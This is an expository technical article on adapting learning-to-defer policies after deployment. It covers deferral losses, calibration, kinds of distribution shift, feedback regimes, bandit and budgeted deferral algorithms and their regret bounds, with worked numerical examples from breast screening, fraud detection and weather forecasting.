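# Adapting learning-to-defer policies after deployment

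## What a deferral policy decides and what changes after deployment

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning for systems in which a model and a human expert share a stream of cases. For each case, the system either returns the model's answer or hands the case to the expert, whose answer is final. Typical uses are medical screening, content moderation and fraud detection, where there are too many cases for people to handle alone, and models and people tend to err on different ones. The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector, decides who answers, and the coverage is the share of cases that the model keeps. Developers usually fit the rule once, on past cases for which they have both the true answers and the expert's answers. The cases and the experts then change, and a frozen policy, meaning one that nobody updates after deployment, starts to assign cases to the model that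 should go to the expert, or the reverse.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a research system for medical imaging that wraps around an existing diagnostic model its users cannot alter for regulatory or commercial reasons. In breast screening, the diagnostic model reads a mammogram and outputs a confidence score for cancer. A second, much simpler model takes only this score as input and either accepts the diagnostic model's result or sends the mammogram to radiologists, who read it in the ordinary way without the model's help. To fit the second model, the developers need a tuning set that records the score, the true disease status and the clinicians' decision for each past case. From these they estimate whether the clinicians or the diagnostic model did better at each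 score, with misses and false alarms weighted as the clinic chooses. They smooth the estimate because cancers are rare and many different cut-offs would fit a small tuning set equally well. The system then defers at the scores where the smoothed estimate favours the clinicians.

On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC deferred some cases to the usual process of two readers plus arbitration. Compared with using that process for every case, it raised specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 0.8 percentage points at comparable sensitivity (the share of cancers caught). Human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, which suggests a coverage of about two thirds. The same method did not help with two of five commercial tuberculosis models. For those two, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible rule directly to the test data, which biases the result in the system's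 favor, and even that rule barely improved on the model alone. No rule based on a model's score can help if the clinicians are no better than the model at any score.

### The loss and the optimal rule

The idea of training a model with a particular decision-maker in mind goes back to *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017). Earlier work on rejection learning let a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty, which implicitly assumed that the decision-maker who took over was equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's actual loss, and proved that the two objectives are equivalent when that loss is constant. In one of their examples, a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. A rejection rule would pass such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite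 its low confidence, and save the doctor's time for illnesses the doctor knows well.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that much later work uses. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true label, $h(x)$ for the model's answer and $m$ for the expert's. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when the model keeps the case. The 0-1 deferral loss counts one for each wrong final answer, whoever gave it:

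$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big]$$

Consulting an expert also takes time and money, so one can add a penalty $c(x)$ to the loss of every deferred case. The penalty is measured in errors, so at $c=0.05$, consulting the expert twenty times adds as much loss as one wrong answer. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a slightly more general version, $\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+\beta$, in which an expert's error can count for more or less than a model's.

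The best rule follows one case at a time. If the model keeps the case, its best answer is the most probable class, and the expected loss is one minus that class's probability. If the system defers, the expected loss is one minus the expert's chance of being right, plus the cost. So the system should defer when

$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)-c(x)\;>\;\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid x)$$

Suppose the model's top class has probability 0.80, the expert is right on 90% of such cases, and the cost of deferring is 0.05. Deferring is then worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is more than 0.80, so the case goes to the expert. If the cost were 0.15, deferring would be worth only 0.75 and the model would handle the case. The expert can be right more often than any classifier using $x$ alone, because a clinician, for example, may also have the patient's history or another scan. The expert's accuracy is an average over all the cases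 that look alike to the model, and it can change for reasons that the inputs do not show.

### How developers fit the rule

Nobody has these probabilities, so developers estimate them, or estimate something that stands in for them. Madras and colleagues trained the classifier and the deferral rule jointly, as neural networks that minimize the expected loss of the whole system. Mozannar and Sontag did it with a single network that has one output $g_k$ per class and an extra output $g_\perp$ for deferral. Since gradient methods cannot minimize the 0-1 loss directly, they proposed a smooth substitute:

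$$-\log\frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k(x)}}\;-\;\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp(x)}}{\sum_{k}e^{g_k(x)}}$$

where both sums run over the classes and the deferral output. On training cases that the expert got wrong, only the left-hand term remains, and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. On cases the expert got right, the other term pushes the deferral output up as well. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the exact minimizer of this loss makes the same decisions as the optimal rule.

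The argument for joint training is that it lets a model of limited capacity specialize. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups, say of patients, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and separates neither, whereas joint training lets it concentrate on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that a specialized classifier is of little use on the cases it was meant to hand over, so the system has no good answer for those cases if conditions change and the reviewers become unavailable.

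The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and fit the deferral rule afterwards, as CoDoC does. A common version trains one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares their confidences. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier never adapts to the expert, but an operator can replace the rule without changing the classifier.

The simplest deferral policy is a confidence threshold. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) set two cut-offs on a mammography model's score, so that the model handled confident negatives and confident positives and a radiologist read everything in between. In a simulation on past German screening data, this raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, while the model correctly dismissed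 63% of exams as normal. The developers of such a system consider the radiologist's accuracy once, when they choose the cut-offs, and the system does not update that estimate afterwards.

All of these rules depend on calibration, though in different ways. When a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8, its prediction is right about 80% of the time. A rule that compares two confidences makes mistakes when either is biased. For example, an overconfident model keeps cases it should defer. A plain threshold requires only that a given score keep corresponding to the same error rate as when the threshold was chosen.

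The problem is subtler with the jointly trained network. The decision uses only which output is largest, but anyone who later wants to add a cost or correct for new class frequencies needs the probabilities themselves. To estimate the expert's accuracy from Mozannar and Sontag's network, one divides the deferral output $s$ (after the softmax, which turns scores into shares that sum to one) by $1-s$. An output of 0.45 gives a plausible accuracy of 0.82, but an output of 0.6 gives 1.5, which is impossible. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the fault to losses that treat deferral as another class. Clipping the estimate at 1 helps little because the result is still overconfident. The paper's own loss models the expert's accuracy separately and keeps it between 0 and 1.

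### What can change, and which term it moves

A trial of Google's mammography model in London shows that a threshold can become outdated. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently alongside human readers at two screening services, as an independent reader and without any deferral rule. They had set its threshold on data from 2016. In 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The model still ranked cases as well as before, with an area under the curve (a measure of ranking in which 1 is perfect) of 0.98 in both periods, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A deferral rule with fixed cut-offs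 on such a score would have misrouted cases for the same reason.

It helps to classify each change by the part of the optimal rule it affects: the model's top probability, the expert's chance of being right, or the cost.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the label probabilities for any given input stay the same. It changes none of the three, provided the expert is also as good as before on each input. The right decision for each $x$ therefore stays the same, though coverage and average loss will change with the mix. The practical harm comes from errors in the estimates, which tend to be worst where training cases were few. New equipment is a common cause of shift. In the older data of Kelly and colleagues, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. It is hard to tell whether this is strictly covariate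 shift, since the newer machine may also change what a given pattern of pixels implies about disease.

Label shift is a change in class frequencies while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. It changes the model's top probability and, less obviously, the expert's chance of being right. Suppose that for one kind of image the probability of disease is 0.1, and that the expert is right on 95% of the healthy cases and 70% of the diseased ones. The expert's overall accuracy is then 0.925 and the model's top probability is 0.90, so with a deferral cost of 0.05 the model keeps the case. If disease becomes more common and the probability for the same image rises to 0.3, the expert's accuracy drops to 0.875 but the model's top probability drops to 0.70, and the case should go to the expert. Standard formulas can correct the class probabilities once someone has estimated the new frequencies,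 but correcting the expert's expected accuracy requires knowing the expert's accuracy on each class. CoDoC is somewhat protected from label shift. It weighs sensitivity against specificity, which are both rates within a class, so a pure label shift does not change its best deferral region as long as clinicians behave the same within each class.

The relation between inputs and labels can also change, which is usually called concept drift. Leitão and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who alter their methods in response to a detection system. The same purchase record then implies a different probability of fraud, which directly makes the model's term wrong. The analysts' accuracy probably falls too, until they notice the change. This kind of change is the hardest to notice without labels, because the inputs may look the same as before.

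In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) model expert drift by letting only the expert's accuracy vary over time in the optimal deferral rule. A radiologist who tires over a shift should therefore receive fewer cases late in the day, even though the images are the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticizes existing methods for assuming that human performance is static.

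When the pool of experts changes, so do the options a deferral policy can choose from. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of available experts as part of the input, so the system picks the best option among those present. A new expert has no track record, so the system must fall back on an average across other experts. This worked well enough for CoDoC. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on readers absent from the tuning data and found that it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one.

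Limited review capacity can raise the effective cost of deferral. If a cost of 0.05 would send 8% of cases to a team that can handle 5%, the effective cost has to rise until only the 5% that would gain the most from review are deferred. A rule that judges each case alone cannot make this adjustment. Leitão and colleagues note that if one analyst is better than all the others at everything, standard methods would send that analyst every deferred case, although it would be more sensible to reserve that analyst for the hardest ones.

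After deployment, several conditions usually change at once. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved CoDoC from Britain to an American screening center, the patients were different, women were screened every year instead of every three, and the radiologists had three-dimensional images that the model did not. The diagnostic model performed visibly worse there. The team left the model unchanged and refitted only the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer. The refitted system's sensitivity was 6.9 percentage points higher than the single human reader's at comparable specificity, with 55% fewer human reads. This result is encouraging, but the refitting required a local dataset with the true outcome and the clinician's decision for every case.

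### What the system learns from its own decisions

Leitão and colleagues centered their critique on missing human answers. Standard methods need the human's answer for every training case, but in fraud detection, analysts may see only about 5% of purchases, the ones on which the model was least confident. Once a deferral rule is running, its records have no human answers for the cases the model kept, and the deferred cases are not a random sample. Mozannar and Sontag had suggested filling in the missing answers with a model of the expert, but Leitão and colleagues argued that this fails when the cases with answers differ systematically from those without. They concluded that learning to defer could not be updated with the data it produces in use, and that it offered nothing for changing environments.

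This seems a fair description of the 2022 methods, at least the jointly trained ones. Several later papers drop some of these assumptions, and what each method can do depends mostly on the feedback it assumes the system will get. Dang and colleagues assume selected-action feedback, or bandit feedback, in which the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. If the model picks one of ten classes and is wrong, the correct class stays hidden. (With two classes, a wrong answer reveals the label, but not what the expert would have said.) *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) assumes review-only feedback, in which the true label becomes known only for cases that went to an expert. Other work assumes the reverse, and *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) mentions work of both kinds. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) considers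 data in which every case has a true label but only some have a human answer, as is natural when outcomes become known on their own and expert opinions cost money.

| Feedback | If the model answers | If the expert answers | What delay and error do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | True label and what the expert would have said | The same | Delay makes every refit lag behind the change; wrong labels bias the estimates for both model and expert |
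| Outcome of the chosen option | Whether the model was right | Whether the expert was right | Delay prolongs bad choices; an error about a rarely chosen option does the most damage |
| Label of reviewed cases only | Nothing | True label and the expert's answer | Labels wait in the review queue; if the expert's answer serves as the label, the expert appears infallible |
| Outcomes always, expert answers only when bought | True label | True label and the expert's answer | Late answers leave the expert's estimate out of date; misrecorded answers bias that estimate only |
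| Nothing | Nothing | The expert's answer at most, unverified | No label can be late or wrong, but mistakes in the model's own outputs can feed back into it |

The rows are idealized. In breast screening, a woman the system clears counts as correctly cleared if no cancer appears later, and both British studies followed women for 39 months to check. For a woman the system recalls, a biopsy can show within weeks whether she has cancer. A screening system therefore has something like review-only feedback in the short run and full labels, though not full expert answers, after three years. Kelly and colleagues could not wait that long, so they reset their threshold mainly on the recall rate, which can be measured without labels.

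Queues also delay feedback. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a label arrives only after the expert has handled the case, so deferring more cases to get more labels also lengthens the wait for them. Mou and colleagues assume that the expert's correctness can be observed only on deferred cases. Between deferrals, their system keeps using the last observed value, which may be badly out of date if the expert hasn't received a case for a while. They also test the system with late, wrong and missing feedback.

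### Regret and the recovered share

Theoretical papers on updating a policy in use mostly measure success by regret, the system's cumulative loss beyond that of a stated comparison policy. Over $T$ cases, with $\pi_t$ for the policy in use at case $t$ and $\pi^*$ for the comparison policy,

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\pi_t,x_t,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\pi^*,x_t,y_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the deferral loss including costs. If a system has a loss of 1,100 over 10,000 cases and the comparison policy would have had 1,000, the regret is 100, or 0.01 per case. Proofs usually show that regret grows more slowly than $T$, as Dang and colleagues do under certain assumptions, so the excess per case shrinks towards zero. Regret includes the price of exploration, which means choosing an option that looks worse at present in order to learn about it.

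The strength of a regret guarantee depends on the comparison policy, which is often the fixed policy that performs best in hindsight. If the experts or cases change a lot, even that policy may perform poorly, and matching it then achieves little. A regret bound also doesn't establish whether updating improved on leaving the policy unchanged by enough to justify the effort.

A more direct measure of that is the recovered share (not a standard name). It uses the losses of three policies on the same cases after the change: the frozen policy, the adapted policy, and a policy refitted with full labels on the new data.

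$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{L_{\text{frozen}}-L_{\text{adapted}}}{L_{\text{frozen}}-L_{\text{refit}}}$$

Suppose the frozen policy has a loss of 14%, the refit 10% and the adapted policy 11%. Adapting has removed 3 of the 4 points that a refit would remove, so the recovered share is 75%. If adapting instead raises the loss to 16%, the share is (14 − 16)/(14 − 10), or −50%, and the operator would have done better to leave the policy alone. The share can also exceed 100%, because a refit on limited data is not the best possible policy. It is unreliable when the change did little harm. If the frozen loss is 10.2% and the refit loss is 10.0%, a difference of 0.1 points in the adapted policy's loss moves the share by 50 points.

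Few papers report all three numbers. CoDoC's American gains are measured against the human reader and the diagnostic model alone, not against the frozen policy. Kelly and colleagues do better than most because they also plot how the old threshold would have performed in the later weeks. This gives a frozen and an adapted figure, but they don't report a refit on fully labeled cases from 2023.

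## Learning from the outcome of the option that was chosen

With selected-action feedback, the system's choices determine which outcomes it records. A deferral policy that simply keeps a success rate for every option and always chooses the highest therefore goes wrong.

Suppose that on one kind of case the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 90%. If the expert gets two or more of the first five such cases wrong, which happens about 8% of the time, the expert's recorded success rate is at most 60% and the system stops deferring these cases. It then receives no more outcomes from the expert, so the estimate never recovers. If the expert had instead got all five right, the system would have kept deferring, and further outcomes would soon have brought the estimate down towards 90%. The system therefore corrects an overestimate of an option by continuing to use it, but an underestimate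 can last indefinitely. An underestimate can also arise when a weak expert improves after deployment, and it lasts because the system sends that expert no cases that would reveal the improvement.

A second bias comes from the mix of cases deferred. If an expert is right on 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, and four in five deferred cases are hard, the expert's recorded success rate is 79%. If four in five of all cases are easy, the expert's average over the whole stream would be 91%, so the recorded rate greatly understates how accurate the expert would be on the cases that the model keeps. Predicting the expert's accuracy from the input can remove some of this bias, but only to the extent that the input shows what makes a case hard.

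The standard correction is importance weighting. The system chooses its option at random, with probabilities that it records, and divides each observed loss by the probability of the choice that revealed it. If $a_t$ is the option chosen on case $t$, $q_t(a)$ the probability of choosing option $a$, and $\ell_t(a)$ the loss that $a$ would bring, the estimate is

$$\hat\ell_t(a)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t=a\}}{q_t(a)}\,\ell_t(a)$$

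If the system chooses an option one time in ten, the estimate of that option's loss is ten times the actual loss when the system chooses it and zero when it doesn't, so on average the estimate equals the loss. This holds however the cases arise, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

Weighting each observed outcome by the inverse of the probability of choosing that option increases the variance of the estimates. With four classes and three experts, there are seven options if each class label counts as one. If the system follows its preferred option on 90% of cases and draws uniformly from all seven on the rest, it chooses any given other option 1.4% of the time, so that option's outcome gets a weight of 70. For an option with a 30% error rate, the standard error of the weighted average is about ten times what full feedback would give on the same cases, so the system needs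 about a hundred times as many cases for the same precision. Cutting exploration from 10% to 1% raises the weight from 70 to 700. A system that explores less chooses apparently worse options less often, but its estimates are noisier.

### An algorithm for a changing pool of experts

Dang and colleagues use importance weighting in an algorithm that learns a classifier and a deferral rule together, from scratch, as cases arrive. It stores a matrix of weights with one row for each class and one for each expert. Multiplying a row by the input gives the score for that class or expert. On each case, the system does the following.

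1. It receives the input and the list of experts who are available.
2. It subtracts the average of the available options' rows from each of those rows, so that their scores sum to zero. The loss function below requires this, and the ranking of the options stays the same. (This is the projection step.)
3. It finds the highest-scoring available option and chooses it with probability $1-\gamma_t$. Otherwise it draws uniformly from all available options, including the favorite.
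4. It issues the chosen label or passes the case to the chosen expert. It then observes whether the label was right, or what the expert cost in error and fees.
5. It computes an importance-weighted surrogate loss as a substitute for the 0-1 loss.
6. It moves the weights a small step down the gradient of that loss, and shrinks the matrix if its overall size exceeds a limit $B$. The gradient does not touch the rows of absent experts, so the system still has what it learned about them when they return.

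The surrogate loss on a case can be written as

$$\hat\Phi_t=\frac{v_t}{q_t(a_t)}\sum_{a\neq a_t}\max\{0,\;1+z_t(a)\}$$

where $z_t(a)$ is the score of option $a$ and the sum runs over the available options that the system did not choose. The factor $v_t$ is 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong label, and one minus the cost for an expert. Reducing this loss lowers the scores of the other options and so raises the relative score of the one that succeeded. A wrong label makes the whole expression zero, which means that the system changes nothing after such a case. The estimate is still right on average, because an option that often fails produces few updates in its own favor. The exception is a case with two classes and no available expert. There a wrong answer reveals the true label, and the algorithm uses the exact loss.

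The latest version of the paper proves that the expected regret against the best fixed weight matrix satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\big((BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of classes plus the number of experts, and $\rho$ limits the length of the input vectors. The power of $T$ comes from the trade-off between exploration and noise. Exploring on a share $\gamma$ of the cases costs up to $\gamma T$, while the noise in the weighted gradients costs something like $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$. The total is smallest when $\gamma$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, and both costs then grow as $T^{2/3}$. The conference abstract states the bound more simply, as $O(N\,T^{2/3})$, without $B$ and $\rho$ and with a lower power of $N$.

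The constants matter in practice. With seven options, Dang and colleagues' argument suggests a limit of $B=7$, which makes $BN^{3/2}$ about 130. Even if $\rho$ has its minimum value of 1 and the hidden constant is also 1, the bound exceeds $T$ until the stream reaches about 2.2 million cases. No system can lose more than $T$ on $T$ cases, so the bound gives no useful limit for shorter streams. It still establishes that the method eventually works under its assumptions, and it shows how the difficulty grows with the number of options.

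Those assumptions are demanding. One is that regret measured by the surrogate loss converts directly into regret measured by the deferral loss, which holds for this surrogate if the class of scoring functions is rich enough. Another is that a single weight matrix attains the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case in the stream. For this surrogate, that requires the matrix to give the best option one fixed score and all the others a second fixed score. A linear function of a varied input will rarely take just two values, so real data are unlikely to satisfy this assumption exactly.

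The paper also gives a faster bound, $O(BN^{3/2}\rho\sqrt{T}+B^2N^3\rho^2)$, for streams on which one option dominates. A label's expected score is its probability, and an expert's is one minus the expected cost. The best option must have at least a share $1-1/\sqrt{T}$ of the total score of all available options, which is 99.7% for 100,000 cases. But the class probabilities sum to one, so even a perfect, free expert cannot have more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if one label is almost certain and every available expert scores close to zero, which leaves hardly any reason to defer. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical low-noise regime and do not claim that their test data meet it.

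Their hardest test uses the first 100,000 texts from Reuters4, a collection of news texts that each belong to one of four topics. They simulated three experts, each of whom starts out perfect on two topics and guesses at random on the other two. During the test these areas of skill drift, so that the expert who knew topics 1 and 2 ends up knowing topics 3 and 4. Each expert is available 70% of the time at first, and this probability then wanders at random. On average over five runs, the experts the system consulted were highly accurate on the cases they received, the overall loss stayed stable, and the system's accuracy rose during the drift.

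This is some evidence that the system adapts, but a recovered share can't be computed from it because the experiments include no frozen policy or refit. The paper's only comparisons are with random choice and, on images, a confidence threshold. The rising accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the system starts with all its weights at zero and must learn the four topics from the same stream on which the experts drift. Including a policy that learned from the first 20,000 texts and then stayed fixed would have helped to separate this initial learning from adaptation to drift. The experiment also used a different rule for the size of each update than the one the theorem covers.

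The image test used photographs with real human annotations. Dang and colleagues divided the annotations among three experts and corrupted those outside each expert's area, which left every expert with an average accuracy of about 44%. The experts' skills and availability stayed fixed. The learned policy reached 65.2% accuracy, against 61.5% for a rule that kept a case when the classifier's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random. The policy's deferral loss was 0.395, against 0.413 for the rule. The policy consulted an expert on about 95% of images and the rule on about 55%. The policy therefore learned whom to ask, but it would be of little use to an operator with limited review capacity.

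### Deferring under a consultation budget

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) makes the limit on review part of the problem. A fixed, pre-trained model and a human share $T$ cases. The model's answers are free, but each consultation with the human has a cost between 0 and 1, and the total must not exceed a budget $b$. The system therefore has to save consultations for the cases that gain most from them.

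Even with perfect foresight, finding the best way to spend the budget is a hard combinatorial problem. The comparison policy is therefore a static one, which defers a case $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and has to respect the budget only on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(x)\,r_H(x)+(1-\pi(x))\,r_M(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad T\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,c(x)]\le b$$

Here $r_H$ and $r_M$ are the expected rewards of the human and the model, and $c$ is the expected cost. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and a budget for 50 consultations. On 100 of the cases the human is 30 percentage points more likely to be right than the model, and on the other 900 the human's advantage is 5 points. The best static policy defers 50 of the 100 cases with the larger advantage and gains 15 correct answers. A system that defers whenever the human is better would use all its consultations on the first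 50 cases to arrive and gain about 4.

Reid and colleagues treat this as a contextual bandit, a standard model of repeated choice in which the learner sees some features, picks an option and observes that option's reward. The system fits separate regressions for the model's reward, the human's reward and the cost of consultation. It computes a confidence region around each estimate, then chooses using the highest rewards and lowest cost within those regions. An option with little data has a wide region, so the system tries it. As outcomes accumulate, the region shrinks and the choice depends more on the option's observed results.

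This approach, called optimism or the upper-confidence-bound principle, needs no random draws or importance weights, but it does need the regressions to have the right form. If the human's accuracy depends on the features in a different way than the system assumes, the confidence regions can be in the wrong place, whereas importance weighting would remain unbiased. The advantage of optimism is that it explores where the estimates are uncertain. The system also chooses only between the model's answer and the human's, so it never issues a label that neither of them gave.

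Reid and colleagues consider both bandit feedback and what they call full information, in which the model's would-be performance is also known for cases that went to the human. For example, an investment firm can work out what a different portfolio would have earned, provided its own trades did not move the market. With full information, the operator can let humans decide while monitoring the model at no risk, then hand a type of case over to the model once its record is good enough. In both settings, the human's performance on cases the model decided remains unknown.

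The paper's regret bounds adapt earlier work by Agrawal and Devanur on budgeted linear bandits. The setting assumes that all cases come from one distribution and that the parameters behind the rewards never change. Shifting data are part of the paper's motivation, but the policy used for comparison assumes no shift. The guarantee therefore covers an operator who does not initially know how good the model and the human are, which is common just after deployment, but it does not cover later changes.

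### Correcting an expert's answer before using it

In ordinary deferral the expert's answer is final, so an expert with a predictable error looks worse than necessary. For example, a forecaster might be consistently 2 degrees too high but would have an average squared error of only 0.5 without that bias. If consulting the forecaster adds a penalty of 0.3 in the same units, the total loss from using the forecast unchanged is 4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 4.8. If the model's own average squared error is 3, the system should not defer. Subtracting 2 degrees from each forecast reduces the loss to 0.8, so the system should then defer every time.

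Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give a method for learning such corrections while also learning whom to ask. The method covers numerical predictions. On each case the system has its own prediction $h$ and either uses it or picks an expert and fixes a correction function $\Delta$. It then pays the fee, receives the expert's answer $m$, and outputs

$$\hat y=m+\Delta(m-h)$$

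The correction depends on how far the expert and the model disagree. In the experiments it is a cubic polynomial with four coefficients that can vary with the context. It can therefore remove a constant bias, rescale the answer, or treat large disagreements differently from small ones. The system fits one correction per expert and another that pools data from all experts. It then mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that expert. The pooled correction is useful for a new expert, and the individual one keeps what the system has learned about an expert who leaves and comes back.

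Learning both things at once brings back the problem of early bad luck in a new form. The losses from the first few purchases reflect a poor correction as well as the quality of the expert. A system that takes them at face value may stop buying, and then the correction never improves. Montreuil and colleagues prove a limit on the total error from unfinished corrections, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of purchases. They use it to widen the confidence regions and to give less weight to purchases made when the system was very uncertain. The system then buys an answer if

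$$\text{expected loss of the model}-\text{expected loss after correction}-\text{fee}+\text{bonus}>0$$

and picks the expert with the highest total. The bonus is large when the system knows little about the expert's corrected loss.

This requires more than selected-action feedback, because the true outcome must become known in every case. The answers of experts the system did not consult can stay hidden. Weather forecasting meets this requirement, since tomorrow's temperature becomes known no matter who predicted it. The system can then measure its own model's error in every case and never has to explore to learn about the model, so only experts receive the exploration bonus.

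The regret grows as $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$ relative to an oracle that knows the probabilities and picks the best expert and the best correction for each context before seeing any answer. The proof assumes that one fixed formula per expert gives the best correction in every context, that expected losses are linear in known features, and that asking an expert does not change the answer or the outcome. The last assumption seems doubtful for people, who may start to compensate if they find out that a system routinely shifts their estimates.

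The experiments used four streams. The experts were simulated sensors or frozen statistical models, and none were human. The results below are the average squared error plus fees on test data, compared with the best of seven online methods that use the expert's answer unchanged.

| Stream | With learned correction | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
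| Melbourne temperatures | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
| Delhi weather | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and most of them probably come from the correction rather than from better deferral. On Jena and Delhi, the system bought an answer on every scored case, so it never had to decide when to rely on the model. Montreuil and colleagues also added the same correction to a more ordinary bandit algorithm, which then did as well as theirs on three of the four streams. When they raised the Jena fee 50-fold, the system bought answers on 0.1% of cases instead of 96%, and its advantage over the best alternative shrank from 7.7% to 0.2%. All seven alternatives keep learning during use, so again there is no comparison with a frozen policy.

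### Learning from past human decisions

An organization may have years of recorded human decisions before it deploys anything. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) learns from such records when each decision is a choice of action, such as the interest rate on a small loan. The records contain only the reward of the action the human took, not what another rate would have earned. The method trains an algorithmic policy together with a router that sends each case to the policy or to a human, so the policy can specialize in cases that people handle badly. Reid and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao on the same general problem, known as counterfactual risk minimization.

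Importance weighting works here too, under the name of inverse propensity weighting. Let $a_i$ be the logged action on case $i$ and $r_i$ its reward. Let $\hat p(a_i\mid x_i)$ be the estimated probability that the human would take that action, $\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$ the probability that the new policy would take it, and $d(x_i)$ the probability that the router would send the case to a human. A simple estimate of what the new team would have earned per case is

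$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\left[d(x_i)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat p(a_i\mid x_i)}\right]$$

For cases that the new policy would still send to a human, the logged reward shows what to expect, as long as people keep deciding as they did before. Cases that the policy would decide itself need weights. For example, if loan officers gave a low rate to 20% of a certain kind of applicant and the new policy would give it to all of them, each logged low-rate loan to these applicants counts five times and their other loans count zero.

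An online system can record the probability with which it chose each option, but when humans made the logged decisions, someone has to estimate those probabilities. The estimates are misleading if the humans acted on information that the log does not contain. Suppose the officers gave low rates to applicants who made a good impression in person. Low-rate loans would look more profitable than they would be if everyone received one, and weights computed from the recorded features would not remove the difference.

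Weighting also fails when people always make the same decision for some kind of case. If officers refuse every applicant below some income, the log has no information about what loans to those applicants would earn, and the probability of approval, which is the denominator of the weight, is zero. Gao and colleagues treat such consistency as possible evidence of expertise, because experienced people who always choose the same action may well be right, and the system can use that. This seems reasonable for triage nurses with clear guidelines, but it is risky where everyone shares the same prejudice, because prejudice and expertise would produce the same pattern in the log.

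Another variant of their method uses a one-class classifier, a model that learns only what the familiar data look like, to detect inputs unlike those in the log. It sends these inputs to a human because people often cope better with novelty. They report that these extensions make the team more robust, both on data with real human decisions and on data with synthetic ones. The method prepares a policy for covariate shift before deployment and does not update it afterwards. If a large part of the input changes at once, it could also send more cases to humans than they can handle.

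An operator cannot tell from the logs of a deterministic deferral rule whether a different rule would be better, just as weighting fails when human decisions are perfectly consistent. If the operator randomizes a small share of the decisions and stores the probabilities, analysts can later use the logs to evaluate rules that nobody had thought of at the time.

### Matching a fixed policy and tracking a moving one

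Two experts might swap strengths halfway through 10,000 cases, with one going from 90% accuracy to 50% and the other from 50% to 90%. Any policy that always uses the same expert makes 3,000 errors. A policy that starts with the better expert and switches at the halfway point makes 1,000. An algorithm can therefore have zero regret against the best fixed choice and still make three times as many errors as necessary.

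No algorithm can match every policy that changes over time either. Dang and colleagues point out that if the true labels are random, a comparison policy chosen with hindsight can be right every time by changing from case to case, while any real system is usually wrong. A useful comparison policy has to lie between a fixed policy and one that may change on every case, for instance by changing only a few times.

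Their setting allows inputs, costs, availability and label probabilities to vary over time in any way, as long as the sequence does not depend on the system's choices. But the bound requires one weight matrix to be best on every case, which fails if the right option for the same input and the same available experts changes during the stream. Without this assumption, the general form of the theorem has an extra term that can grow in proportion to $T$. The bound therefore covers a changing mix of cases, and experts who come and go, much better than it covers experts who improve or decline. The bounds of Reid and colleagues and of Montreuil and colleagues assume fixed parameters, so they have the same weakness.

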